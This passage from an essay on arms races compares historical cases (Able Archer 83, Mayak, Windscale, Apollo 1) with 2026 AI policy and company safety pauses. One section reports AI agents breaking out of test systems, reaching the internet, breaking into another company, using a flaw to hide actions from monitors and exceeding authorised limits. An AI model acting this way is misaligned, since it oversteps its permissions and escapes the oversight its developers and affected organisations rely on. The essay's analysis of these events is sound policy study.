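Crowe's approach did not protect Britain from mistakes about capability. In 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. They had heard that German yards were secretly speeding up construction. Newspapers demanded eight new British ships, and the government eventually agreed to build them all. In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service, counting battlecruisers.

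It is hard to show that Crowe's memorandum made anything worse. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, praised it and sent it to the Prime Minister, but Grey had already backed France in its dispute with Germany over Morocco and allowed military talks with the French. Britain had also launched HMS *Dreadnought* the year before. The memorandum justified an existing policy and perhaps made it harder to change.

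The naval race was also fading before the war. From 1912 Germany put more of its money into the army, and its relations with Britain improved. The war began in 1914 with a crisis in the Balkans and the mobilisation of land armies, and Britain joined after Germany invaded Belgium. A dataset that codes Britain and Germany as a race followed by war is accurate, but the naval race may have mattered mainly because it had pushed Britain towards France and Russia years earlier.

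Henry Kissinger ended his 2011 book *On China* with Crowe's memorandum, worried that Americans and Chinese would reason about each other as Crowe had about Germany. If a rival's intentions don't matter, it can reassure others only by becoming weaker, which a rising state is unlikely to do.

### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983, when relations with Moscow were very bad, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In March President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been instructing its officers abroad, under a programme called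 RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in ministries.

During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and some prepared to use nuclear weapons. The meaning of these actions has been disputed ever since. In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe they faced a real danger of imminent conflict. The agencies thought much of the Soviet alarm was propaganda.

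In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that judgement as overconfident. In a secret review, released in 2015, the board argued that the Soviets had been genuinely worried and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. The board also described a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the score was about 45. A government that trusted such a score might think waiting was riskier than attacking.

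Some historians think the danger is a myth. Using Soviet-bloc archives, Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was barely working in 1983 and that Soviet commanders treated Able Archer much like the earlier NATO exercises they had watched every autumn. Mark Kramer has also found no sign in the available Politburo records that Soviet leaders discussed the exercise as a possible attack.

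The two accounts are closer than they seem, because air commanders can put nuclear aircraft on alert as a precaution without anyone in the Kremlin expecting war that week. There is strong evidence for the alert but little evidence that top leaders feared an imminent attack. The episode could be dangerous even without that fear. If American commanders had responded with an alert of their own, each side would have had a real alert to worry about. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against doing so, and the 1990 review says that the officers in charge acted on instinct rather than informed guidance.

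The "evil empire" speech can't have started RYaN, which began almost two years earlier. But Reagan had already said at his first presidential press conference, in January 1981, that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. New American missiles, naval exercises near Soviet waters and memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 also gave Moscow reasons to worry. No source separates the effect of the speeches from that of the missiles, but it seems likely that the missiles mattered more.

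A leader can use hostile language about a rival and still recognize its fears, as Reagan did. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He did not change his mind about communism, but he later signed arms agreements with Moscow.

### Battleships and computing clusters

The statistical studies all start from military budgets, which would miss most of the AI race. Suppose a country spends $900 billion on its armed forces and its companies spend $200 billion on AI. The next year the military budget rises by 3% and the companies double their spending. By Diehl's threshold of 8%, the country is not racing. If the companies' spending counts as military, the total has grown by more than 20%, well above the threshold. It isn't obvious whether to count that spending, because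 the same chips can be used for customer service or for planning an air campaign.

British observers overestimated the German fleet even though they could watch battleships being built in German shipyards. AI is harder to monitor. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could check the military uses only by looking deep into a rival's economic and military secrets. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

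A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), calls a contest over chips, computing power and talent a "latent" arms race and argues that such races are the kind most closely linked to war. If so, studies based on budgets may understate the danger. But the thesis relies on historical cases, not on a count of latent races that did and did not lead to war, so it has the same selection problem that troubled Wallace's critics. It also argues, as the critics do, that talk of an arms race helps to create one. The statistical studies can't test this, because researchers applied the label to past races long afterwards.

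The lesson that best carries over to AI is that mistaken beliefs about a rival can be dangerous. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also worries that a mistaken fear of a rival's AI could lead to an attack on it. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, because planners could never test a disarming first strike and defenders would have many ways to spoil it. They could both be right, because a state may fear an attack that its rival cannot carry out or does not intend. In 1983, some Soviet officials feared a NATO attack although NATO had no plan for one.

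Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a quicker and more open race could be safer. The naval scare of 1909 gives her some support, since British fears grew out of rumours about secret shipbuilding. But Britain learned the truth when the ships went into service. A government that hears of a secret breakthrough in a rival's AI laboratory may have no similar way to learn the truth, because a model can run on existing computers without changing how they look.

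Crowe's less sinister explanation, that a country might become dominant unintentionally by pursuing its commercial interests, also applies to AI. Tirpitz's battleships were built for war, but a company that trains a model for commercial use could give its government a decisive strategic advantage that nobody in the government had planned. Knowing that the government had wanted only prosperity would then do little to reassure its rivals.

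## Has fear of a rival led to skipped safety precautions?

An arms race can kill people without causing a war, because builders in a hurry may skip precautions. In the race models, builders who dread a rival's victory take less care. It is harder to tell whether this fear contributed to real accidents, because large projects also face pressure from budgets, careers and deadlines, and managers rarely record which pressure made them skip a test.

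It helps to separate three claims about any decision to skip a safety precaution. The first is that someone cited the rival, which is usually easy to show. The second is that people would have taken more care without the rival. The third is that talk of the rival hid another motive, such as profit.

### Mayak

After Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of building a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Prisoners helped build the plutonium works at Mayak, in the Urals, where the first reactor reached full power in June 1948.

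By January 1949 the tubes that held the fuel in the Soviet reactor at Mayak were corroding and leaking. The safest course was to discard the fuel and wait for a fresh load, but the Soviet Union had almost no spare uranium, and the delay might have lasted a year. The programme's leaders chose to save the fuel. Workers removed tens of thousands of radioactive fuel slugs from the reactor, sorted them and loaded them again after repairs. Mayak's reactor workers received an average dose of almost one sievert that year, nearly fifty times the yearly average that international guidelines now allow. The first Soviet bomb test took place that August.

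From 1949 to 1956 the plant also discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied water to villages downstream. The authorities did not warn the villagers, and later moved about 7,500 of them away.

Fear of American power was probably decisive in 1949, since the hurry is hard to explain without it. But David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin did not expect an early war and worried more that Washington would use its monopoly to extract concessions. That fear rested on America having a weapon that Russia lacked. Stalin had also regarded capitalist states as enemies for decades, so he did not need a new hostile description to be alarmed.

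A police state could force prisoners and villagers to bear the risks of its hurry, and the United States did something similar while it was ahead. In December 1949, the operators of the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual three months or so, releasing roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine over the surrounding country. Officials skipped this known precaution because the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air, and they kept the release secret from the public until 1986.

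Fear explains Mayak's worst single accident less well. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling failed, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years. Poor maintenance and faulty instruments are enough to explain the explosion, and secrecy prevented outsiders from complaining about either. The CIA heard about the accident but did not publicise it.

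### Windscale

Eleven days later, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found that one of their two plutonium reactors was on fire. The graphite in the core stored energy as it absorbed radiation, and the operators had to heat the graphite periodically to release this energy. On 8 October they heated the core a second time because the first attempt seemed to be fading. Their instruments did not cover the hottest parts of the core. Workers put the fire out with water on 11 October, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. By one later estimate, the radioactive material released caused about 240 cancers.

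The official inquiry, led by the physicist William Penney, blamed the second heating but also criticised the instruments and the organisation. Engineers had loaded the reactors with extra cartridges to make tritium for hydrogen bombs, and had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to keep up the nuclear reaction. Lorna Arnold's history *Windscale 1957* (1992) describes an overstretched staff trying to meet growing military orders.

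Much of the hurry came from Britain's relations with its ally, the United States. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. That October the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed its own bomb so that no future Foreign Secretary would be lectured by an American Secretary of State as he had been. By 1957 the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to show that Britain could build a hydrogen bomb and deserved to be a partner again, and he had to do it before a test ban made that impossible.

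Britain would hardly have wanted hydrogen bombs without the Soviet Union. But the Soviet threat had existed for a decade, so it doesn't explain why 1957 and 1958 mattered so much. Windscale therefore suggests that a deadline and somebody to impress can be enough to make people take shortcuts, even without a hated enemy.

The harm from secrecy came after the fire, when Macmillan withheld Penney's full report and published a summary that put more weight on the operators' mistakes. He wrote in his diary that publishing the full report might jeopardize his chance of getting Congress to restore cooperation. Congress restored it in 1958, and the public could not read the report until 1988.

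Despite the hurry, the project had included one expensive precaution. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on filters at the top of the chimneys when construction was well under way. Engineers mocked them as his follies, but the filters kept the release from being much worse.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and a lot of nylon and other material that burned fiercely in it. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

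President Kennedy had set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade to beat the Soviet Union. In 1962 he told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space" for its own sake. Although he wanted a victory over communism, in 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together.

NASA's review board concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". It could not identify the spark that started the fire, and it did not blame competition with the Russians or schedule pressure. Engineers had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it was lighter and simpler than a mixture, and it had worked on every previous American spaceflight. That success probably made them complacent. An internal review in December 1965 had criticised the spacecraft's builder for poor work and lateness, so schedule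 pressure was also a problem.

Soviet secrecy may have mattered a little. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in an oxygen fire in 1961, and the Soviet government hid the accident for 25 years. But NASA already had warnings from fires in American test chambers.

NASA then stopped flying astronauts for more than twenty months. It redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviet Union and Kennedy's deadline. A long safety pause does not always mean losing a race, although NASA could not have known this in 1967. The Soviet Union also had a fatal accident that April.

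The contest with Moscow probably explains why NASA hurried Apollo, but the agency could be careless without a race. The shuttle program had no competitor to beat when seven astronauts died in the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, yet the presidential commission that investigated listed pressure from the launch schedule among the causes.

### The California bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. According to Transformer, the firm's campaign website warned that China would take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

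China was only one of the arguments industry advocates used against SB 1047. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that they also made heavy use of ordinary economic arguments, but argues that appeals to national security work best in Washington. It reports Marc Andreessen's claim that policymakers there who favoured regulation shifted their focus to beating China once he brought it up.

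Newsom did not use the argument in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He may also have had unstated reasons, since AI companies matter a great deal to California's economy.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, so fear of losing to China was, if anything, easier to stir up in 2025. The bill had changed more than the state of the race, since SB 53 dropped the broad liability that companies had disliked most.

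Opponents of SB 1047 made the China argument, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it may also have had a financial motive for making the argument, though that doesn't mean its partners were insincere.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. Such state laws show that a country can talk constantly about a race with China and still add safety rules. But they may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law.

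### Twelve days in Washington

On 21 May 2026, the White House called off President Trump's signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have invited companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licence requirement, slow American companies and give China the lead. Fortune (2026) also credits lobbying by tech figures.

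Other explanations circulated the same day. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources thought that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources pointed out that several chief executives could not attend (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Trump also said that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers" of jobs and that the order could have been a "blocker" (Mitchell, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, 2026).

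On 2 June Trump signed an order after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. The main known change cut the government's early look at a model from 90 days to 30. Trump's suspicion of China can hardly have faded in twelve days, so it was not enough to stop the whole order, though it may have helped to shorten the review.

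The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model before the company gives it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners had the model for three weeks before the public did, the government could have had it for more than seven weeks before release. Several news reports and commentaries instead describe 30 days of testing before release. The order applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and it states that the relevant section does not authorise a licence requirement. The leaked draft contained the same disclaimer, so it already ruled out what Sacks was worried about.

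Even a 90-day review might shorten the American lead by less than Trump feared. A company can train its next model while officials test the finished one, so the review would delay sales and public use but not research. If American companies were six months ahead, they would lose half that lead only if they stopped all other work during the 90 days. A company that has spent billions on a model may care more about the delayed sales than about China, but helping China is a more attractive objection to raise with a president than losing a quarter's revenue.

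Another reply, from Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, is that China has stayed in the race under rules more burdensome than either version of Trump's order. Since 2023 China has required companies to test public chatbots before release with thousands of questions on political and social topics, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Some companies waited months for approval. Chinese AI largely caught up with American AI over the same period. Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for this, and Chinese companies might have caught up faster without them. The rules also mostly restrict speech, so they are a poor guide to how burdensome tests for dangerous capabilities would be.

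The evidence that the China argument influenced the decision is stronger here than in California, because Trump gave it as his reason at the time. The argument probably contributed to the delay, along with industry pressure and a general dislike of regulation, but nobody outside the White House can tell how much each factor mattered. Trump spoke of a lead, though, and did not mention Chinese values in these remarks. The order mentions "adversaries" who steal American technology but names no rival country.

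The policy that followed does not look much like one driven by fear of Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in August the White House exempted publicly downloadable Chinese models from the testing programme. At about the same time, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that regulation would "strangle growth, development and innovation", an economic argument that does not depend on China.

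### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In the AI strategy the Pentagon issued on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth may have meant the alignment of AI with its makers' goals, or that offices should stop waiting until all of them agree. He did not define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", between remarks about how quickly the department adopts new tools. Because both readings are possible, the sentence by itself is weaker evidence than it looks.

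The rest of the memorandum is less ambiguous. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff must remove whatever slows experiments and deployment. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not in a statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them.

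The Pentagon could deploy a model quickly without testing it less if developers gave the government early access, as Trump's June order later invited them to do. Tests could then start before the 30 days begin. Without early access, a thorough evaluation that takes two months would finish after soldiers had started using the model.

This is the clearest American case of a government telling its own staff to take less care because of a race. The instruction came from someone with authority to give it, whereas opponents of SB 1047 only used advertisements to ask voters to complain. The order to remove barriers isn't yet evidence of harm, because it doesn't show which tests the board waived or whether anything went wrong as a result.

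The memorandum is also poor evidence about hostile descriptions of China. Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never names China or discusses any rival's political system. A military department prepares to fight all sorts of enemies and might want new tools quickly regardless of how it viewed China. Hegseth also contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and demands models free of restrictions on lawful military use, which seems aimed more at American critics than at China.

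### Anthropic's pause condition

Companies can also skip their own precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build those safeguards, it had to stop, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made stopping depend on what competitors did.

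The new conditions apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the pace of 2018 to 2024 into one. They work like this:

| Anthropic's position | Its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Has such a model, or soon will | Clear evidence that none will have one soon | To delay until it can show that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
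| Has such a model | Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, have contained the risk | To delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| Has such a model | At least one is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and is where the policy changed most. Anthropic says that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It admits that this had not happened yet. The company gave up its unconditional promise in case keeping it later turned out to be a mistake.

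"Competitors" here means AI developers. The conditions do not mention China, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. They are close enough that Anthropic could seldom be sure of a significant lead even without Chinese competition. Rivalry with these American companies can explain the new wording, and hostility to the CCP played no visible part in it.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were too hard for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report describing the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Rivalry with China may have contributed indirectly to the second reason. Anthropic says that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness, and talk of a race with China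 has helped cause that shift.

In a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes "significant responsibility" for the change argues that it is smaller than it seems. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A reader replied in the comments that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, and that the move to a conditional one was "massive". The reader seems right about the text. A promise that a company may rewrite is weaker than it sounds, but the company still has to make the change publicly.

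Competition was probably decisive here, since Anthropic built the condition around it. Competition could also be a pretext, because a company that no longer has to stop can keep earning money. One test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it ever delays something when the policy doesn't require it to.

### When companies stopped anyway

In 2026 both leading American companies delayed some of their work, during what was widely called a race. OpenAI was the first. In July a large group of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported a two-week pause in training meant to prepare models for release.

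OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some found unknown software flaws, got out and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

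Outsiders could check only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found another flaw during a review earlier in the year that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

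In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed its pretraining to strengthen security.

These decisions count against the claim that a race makes companies ignore every danger. Neither company waited for Chinese developers to stop first. But the pauses were short. If the American lead is six months, OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days add up to about 14% of it, and the first did not cover all training. The pauses also mostly came after something had gone wrong, as NASA's did in 1967, which would be too late if the first accident were a catastrophe.

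Self-interest can make companies cautious as well as hasty. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it had customers, lawyers and regulators to consider. This gives some hope that ordinary business pressure can slow a race, but it also makes the pauses weak evidence that companies would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed them.

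Shelving a release is a smaller step than pausing training, because the company can keep using and improving the model internally. The public is then safer from misuse, but the race continues out of sight. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them wanted their companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, but China does not come up, at least in that summary.

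The White House has been less willing to slow down than the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that in September officials were wary of anything that might reduce the US lead, while Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown and hoped its rivals would join. Companies that had just seen their own agents break out were asking for rules, and the government refused, citing China. That fits the view that fear of a rival obstructs regulation more than it makes engineers careless. The president's dislike of regulation and the companies' preference for slowing down together could also explain it.

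### Precautions against the rival

Suspicion of China has sometimes made American officials more careful about releasing models. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that they were using export controls to decide whether American models could be released to the public, only to approved users, or not at all. He calls this a licensing system in all but name. The officials did this partly because they suspected that people in China would use the models to attack American infrastructure. China, fearing the same from America, was moving towards similar limits on its own best models.

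So the same fear that helped to shorten a voluntary review also supported something close to a compulsory one. The two cases differ in what officials were trying to prevent. Restricting access guards against a rival's misuse and may limit the harm from a badly behaved model, but it doesn't make the model behave better inside the company that built it. A government preoccupied with its rival could end up restricting access well but testing models poorly.

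Chinese companies have probably skipped more precautions than American ones, at least in public. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of 857 model releases up to September 2026, of which only 3.6%, about 31, came with a safety report published by the developer. Fear of losing to America might be a reason, but so might small safety teams or a government that long cared more about censorship than accidents, and the count can't distinguish between these.

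That has begun to change, even though the competition is as intense as ever. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek paid outsiders to examine whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of another. Thorbecke attributes the change both to pressure from Chinese officials and to the debate abroad, but doubts it will be enough.

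Reports like these could affect what American companies have to do. If every other developer close to a highly capable model, including Chinese developers, could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic's policy would require the company to delay until it had contained the risk at least as well.

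## What China and the United States appear to want from AI

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories, and that their goal is not AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The committee had called the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan's testimony contradicts the usual assumption of American officials who resist safety rules for fear of China, which is that China's leaders are trying to build the same thing as American companies.

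If Chan is right, the hostile picture of China's aims is partly mistaken, whatever one thinks of the CCP. Chinese officials also have a hostile picture of American aims, which may be partly wrong too.

### Beijing's plans

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about a Chinese race to AGI. That sounds more ambitious than Transformer's wording, "a world leader", but the Chinese word translated as "primary" can mean "major" as well as "main". The sceptic points out that Beijing was then most interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation, none of which requires AGI.

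The government's main AI policy since then has been "AI+", a drive to spread the use of AI throughout the country. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. How ambitious the target is depends heavily on what counts as integration.

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. In Euclera's translation, the planners promise to encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter that examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, calls the reference to general AI the most novel addition. The term had not appeared in a major national policy document before, apart from a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023.

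The newsletter describes the phrase as cautious because "exploring pathways" sets no date and favours no method. It adds that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which doesn't carry all the associations that AGI has for Americans. But *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses the stronger translation, "artificial general intelligence".

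The rest of the plan mostly supports the cautious reading. It lists eight frontier fields of science, and the AI entry mentions chips, software, interpretability and data governance but not general AI, although the brain science entry includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The detail that best fits a sprint is a promise to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", but such a study doesn't commit China to building them.

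Other analysts broadly agree with Chan. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritizes wide use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier, which fits what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China. Analysts disagree more about how special Chinese leaders consider AI. On the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass 2026), Chan called the leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" and compared their approach to their earlier embrace of computers and the internet. But Arcesati thinks Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology (*China's next five-year bet on AI*).

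### What the spending shows

Chan told the committee that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each and about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Alibaba accounts for only part of China's investment, and the Chinese government has also set up a $138 billion venture fund, with robotics as a key target. Still, these figures don't suggest that China is trying to outspend the United States to reach AGI.

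China's spending on AI may not show how much it wants AGI, because a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would spend much like one that didn't care about it. China might not be able to outspend America even if it wanted to. Chan says Chinese companies lack both capital and advanced chips. R. David Edelman, a former Obama official who appeared on the same podcast, suspects that a handful of American technology companies have more free cash than the CCP could put into AI.

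After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government racing to AGI would presumably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing's response is therefore more informative than the totals and is probably the best evidence for Chan's reading, although a government that expected a long race might also give up some speed now to become independent later.

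China is rushing to make its own chips. Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and says two rounds of American controls started it in earnest, the first against Huawei and the second in 2022 and 2023. In 2025, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia once held 90% or more.

Critics of the race narrative predict this kind of response, a huge national project that follows American moves. But those moves were bans on chips and machinery, and Beijing might have reacted the same way if American officials had been polite. China's ambitions in chips also predate the controls. In 2014, it had already set out to become a global leader by 2030. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions and statements together strengthened the nationalists in Beijing and so created a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he concedes that we may never know.

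Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their best models for free, so anyone can download and modify them. A government that expected the best model to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to allow this. But free models can help a company that is behind win users, and Beijing could stop the releases at any time.

### The people in China who do want AGI

Some heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American one does. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* suggests there are more. It quotes Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, on a plan to build an AI "brain", equip it with hands and feet, and let it improve by learning from the results of its own actions.

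Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that China is further along in building AI that improves itself than many people in the West realise. According to Mint, she says they miss this partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If so, counting how often Chinese sources mention AGI will underestimate Chinese interest in it.

China could also get AGI without its government ever deciding to race for it. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones. If the gap is six months and stays there, China would get AGI about six months after the United States by following its lead. An American sprint would then help the CCP get AGI sooner, and the CCP getting AGI is what supporters of a sprint most want to prevent. They could reply that a six-month lead might be decisive, or that better controls would widen it.

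### Copying and smuggling

The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of using "industrial scale" distillation to copy American models without permission. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit among them, and reports that the Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies called the companies' efforts "aggressive, malicious", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

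Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported distillation campaigns against their models. They compete with the companies they accuse, but it would be odd if all three had made up the same accusation. Chan takes the reports seriously and wants to stop the practice. He also says distillation can't explain all of China's progress, because there is a limit to how much it can improve a model and Chinese companies publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

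The evidence of chip smuggling varies from case to case. American prosecutors have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping to send servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched leading American ones, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Beijing disputes this, and Moonshot has not responded. American lawmakers also complain that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, but they describe this as a loophole in export controls. A bill to close it is still before Congress.

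If the accusations are true, Chinese companies want better models and more chips than the controls allow, and some will break rules to get them. A company might do that for commercial reasons alone, so the accusations are little evidence of what the government would do with AGI. The companies and the government may also want different things, since Beijing limited imports of a chip that Chinese companies presumably wanted to buy.

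American and Chinese sources interpreted the same hardware to fit what they already believed. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official texts about the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train R1. American officials treated DeepSeek's success as proof that US export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that the "technology blockade" had failed. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu were less triumphant than state media and noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

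### Soldiers, police and censors

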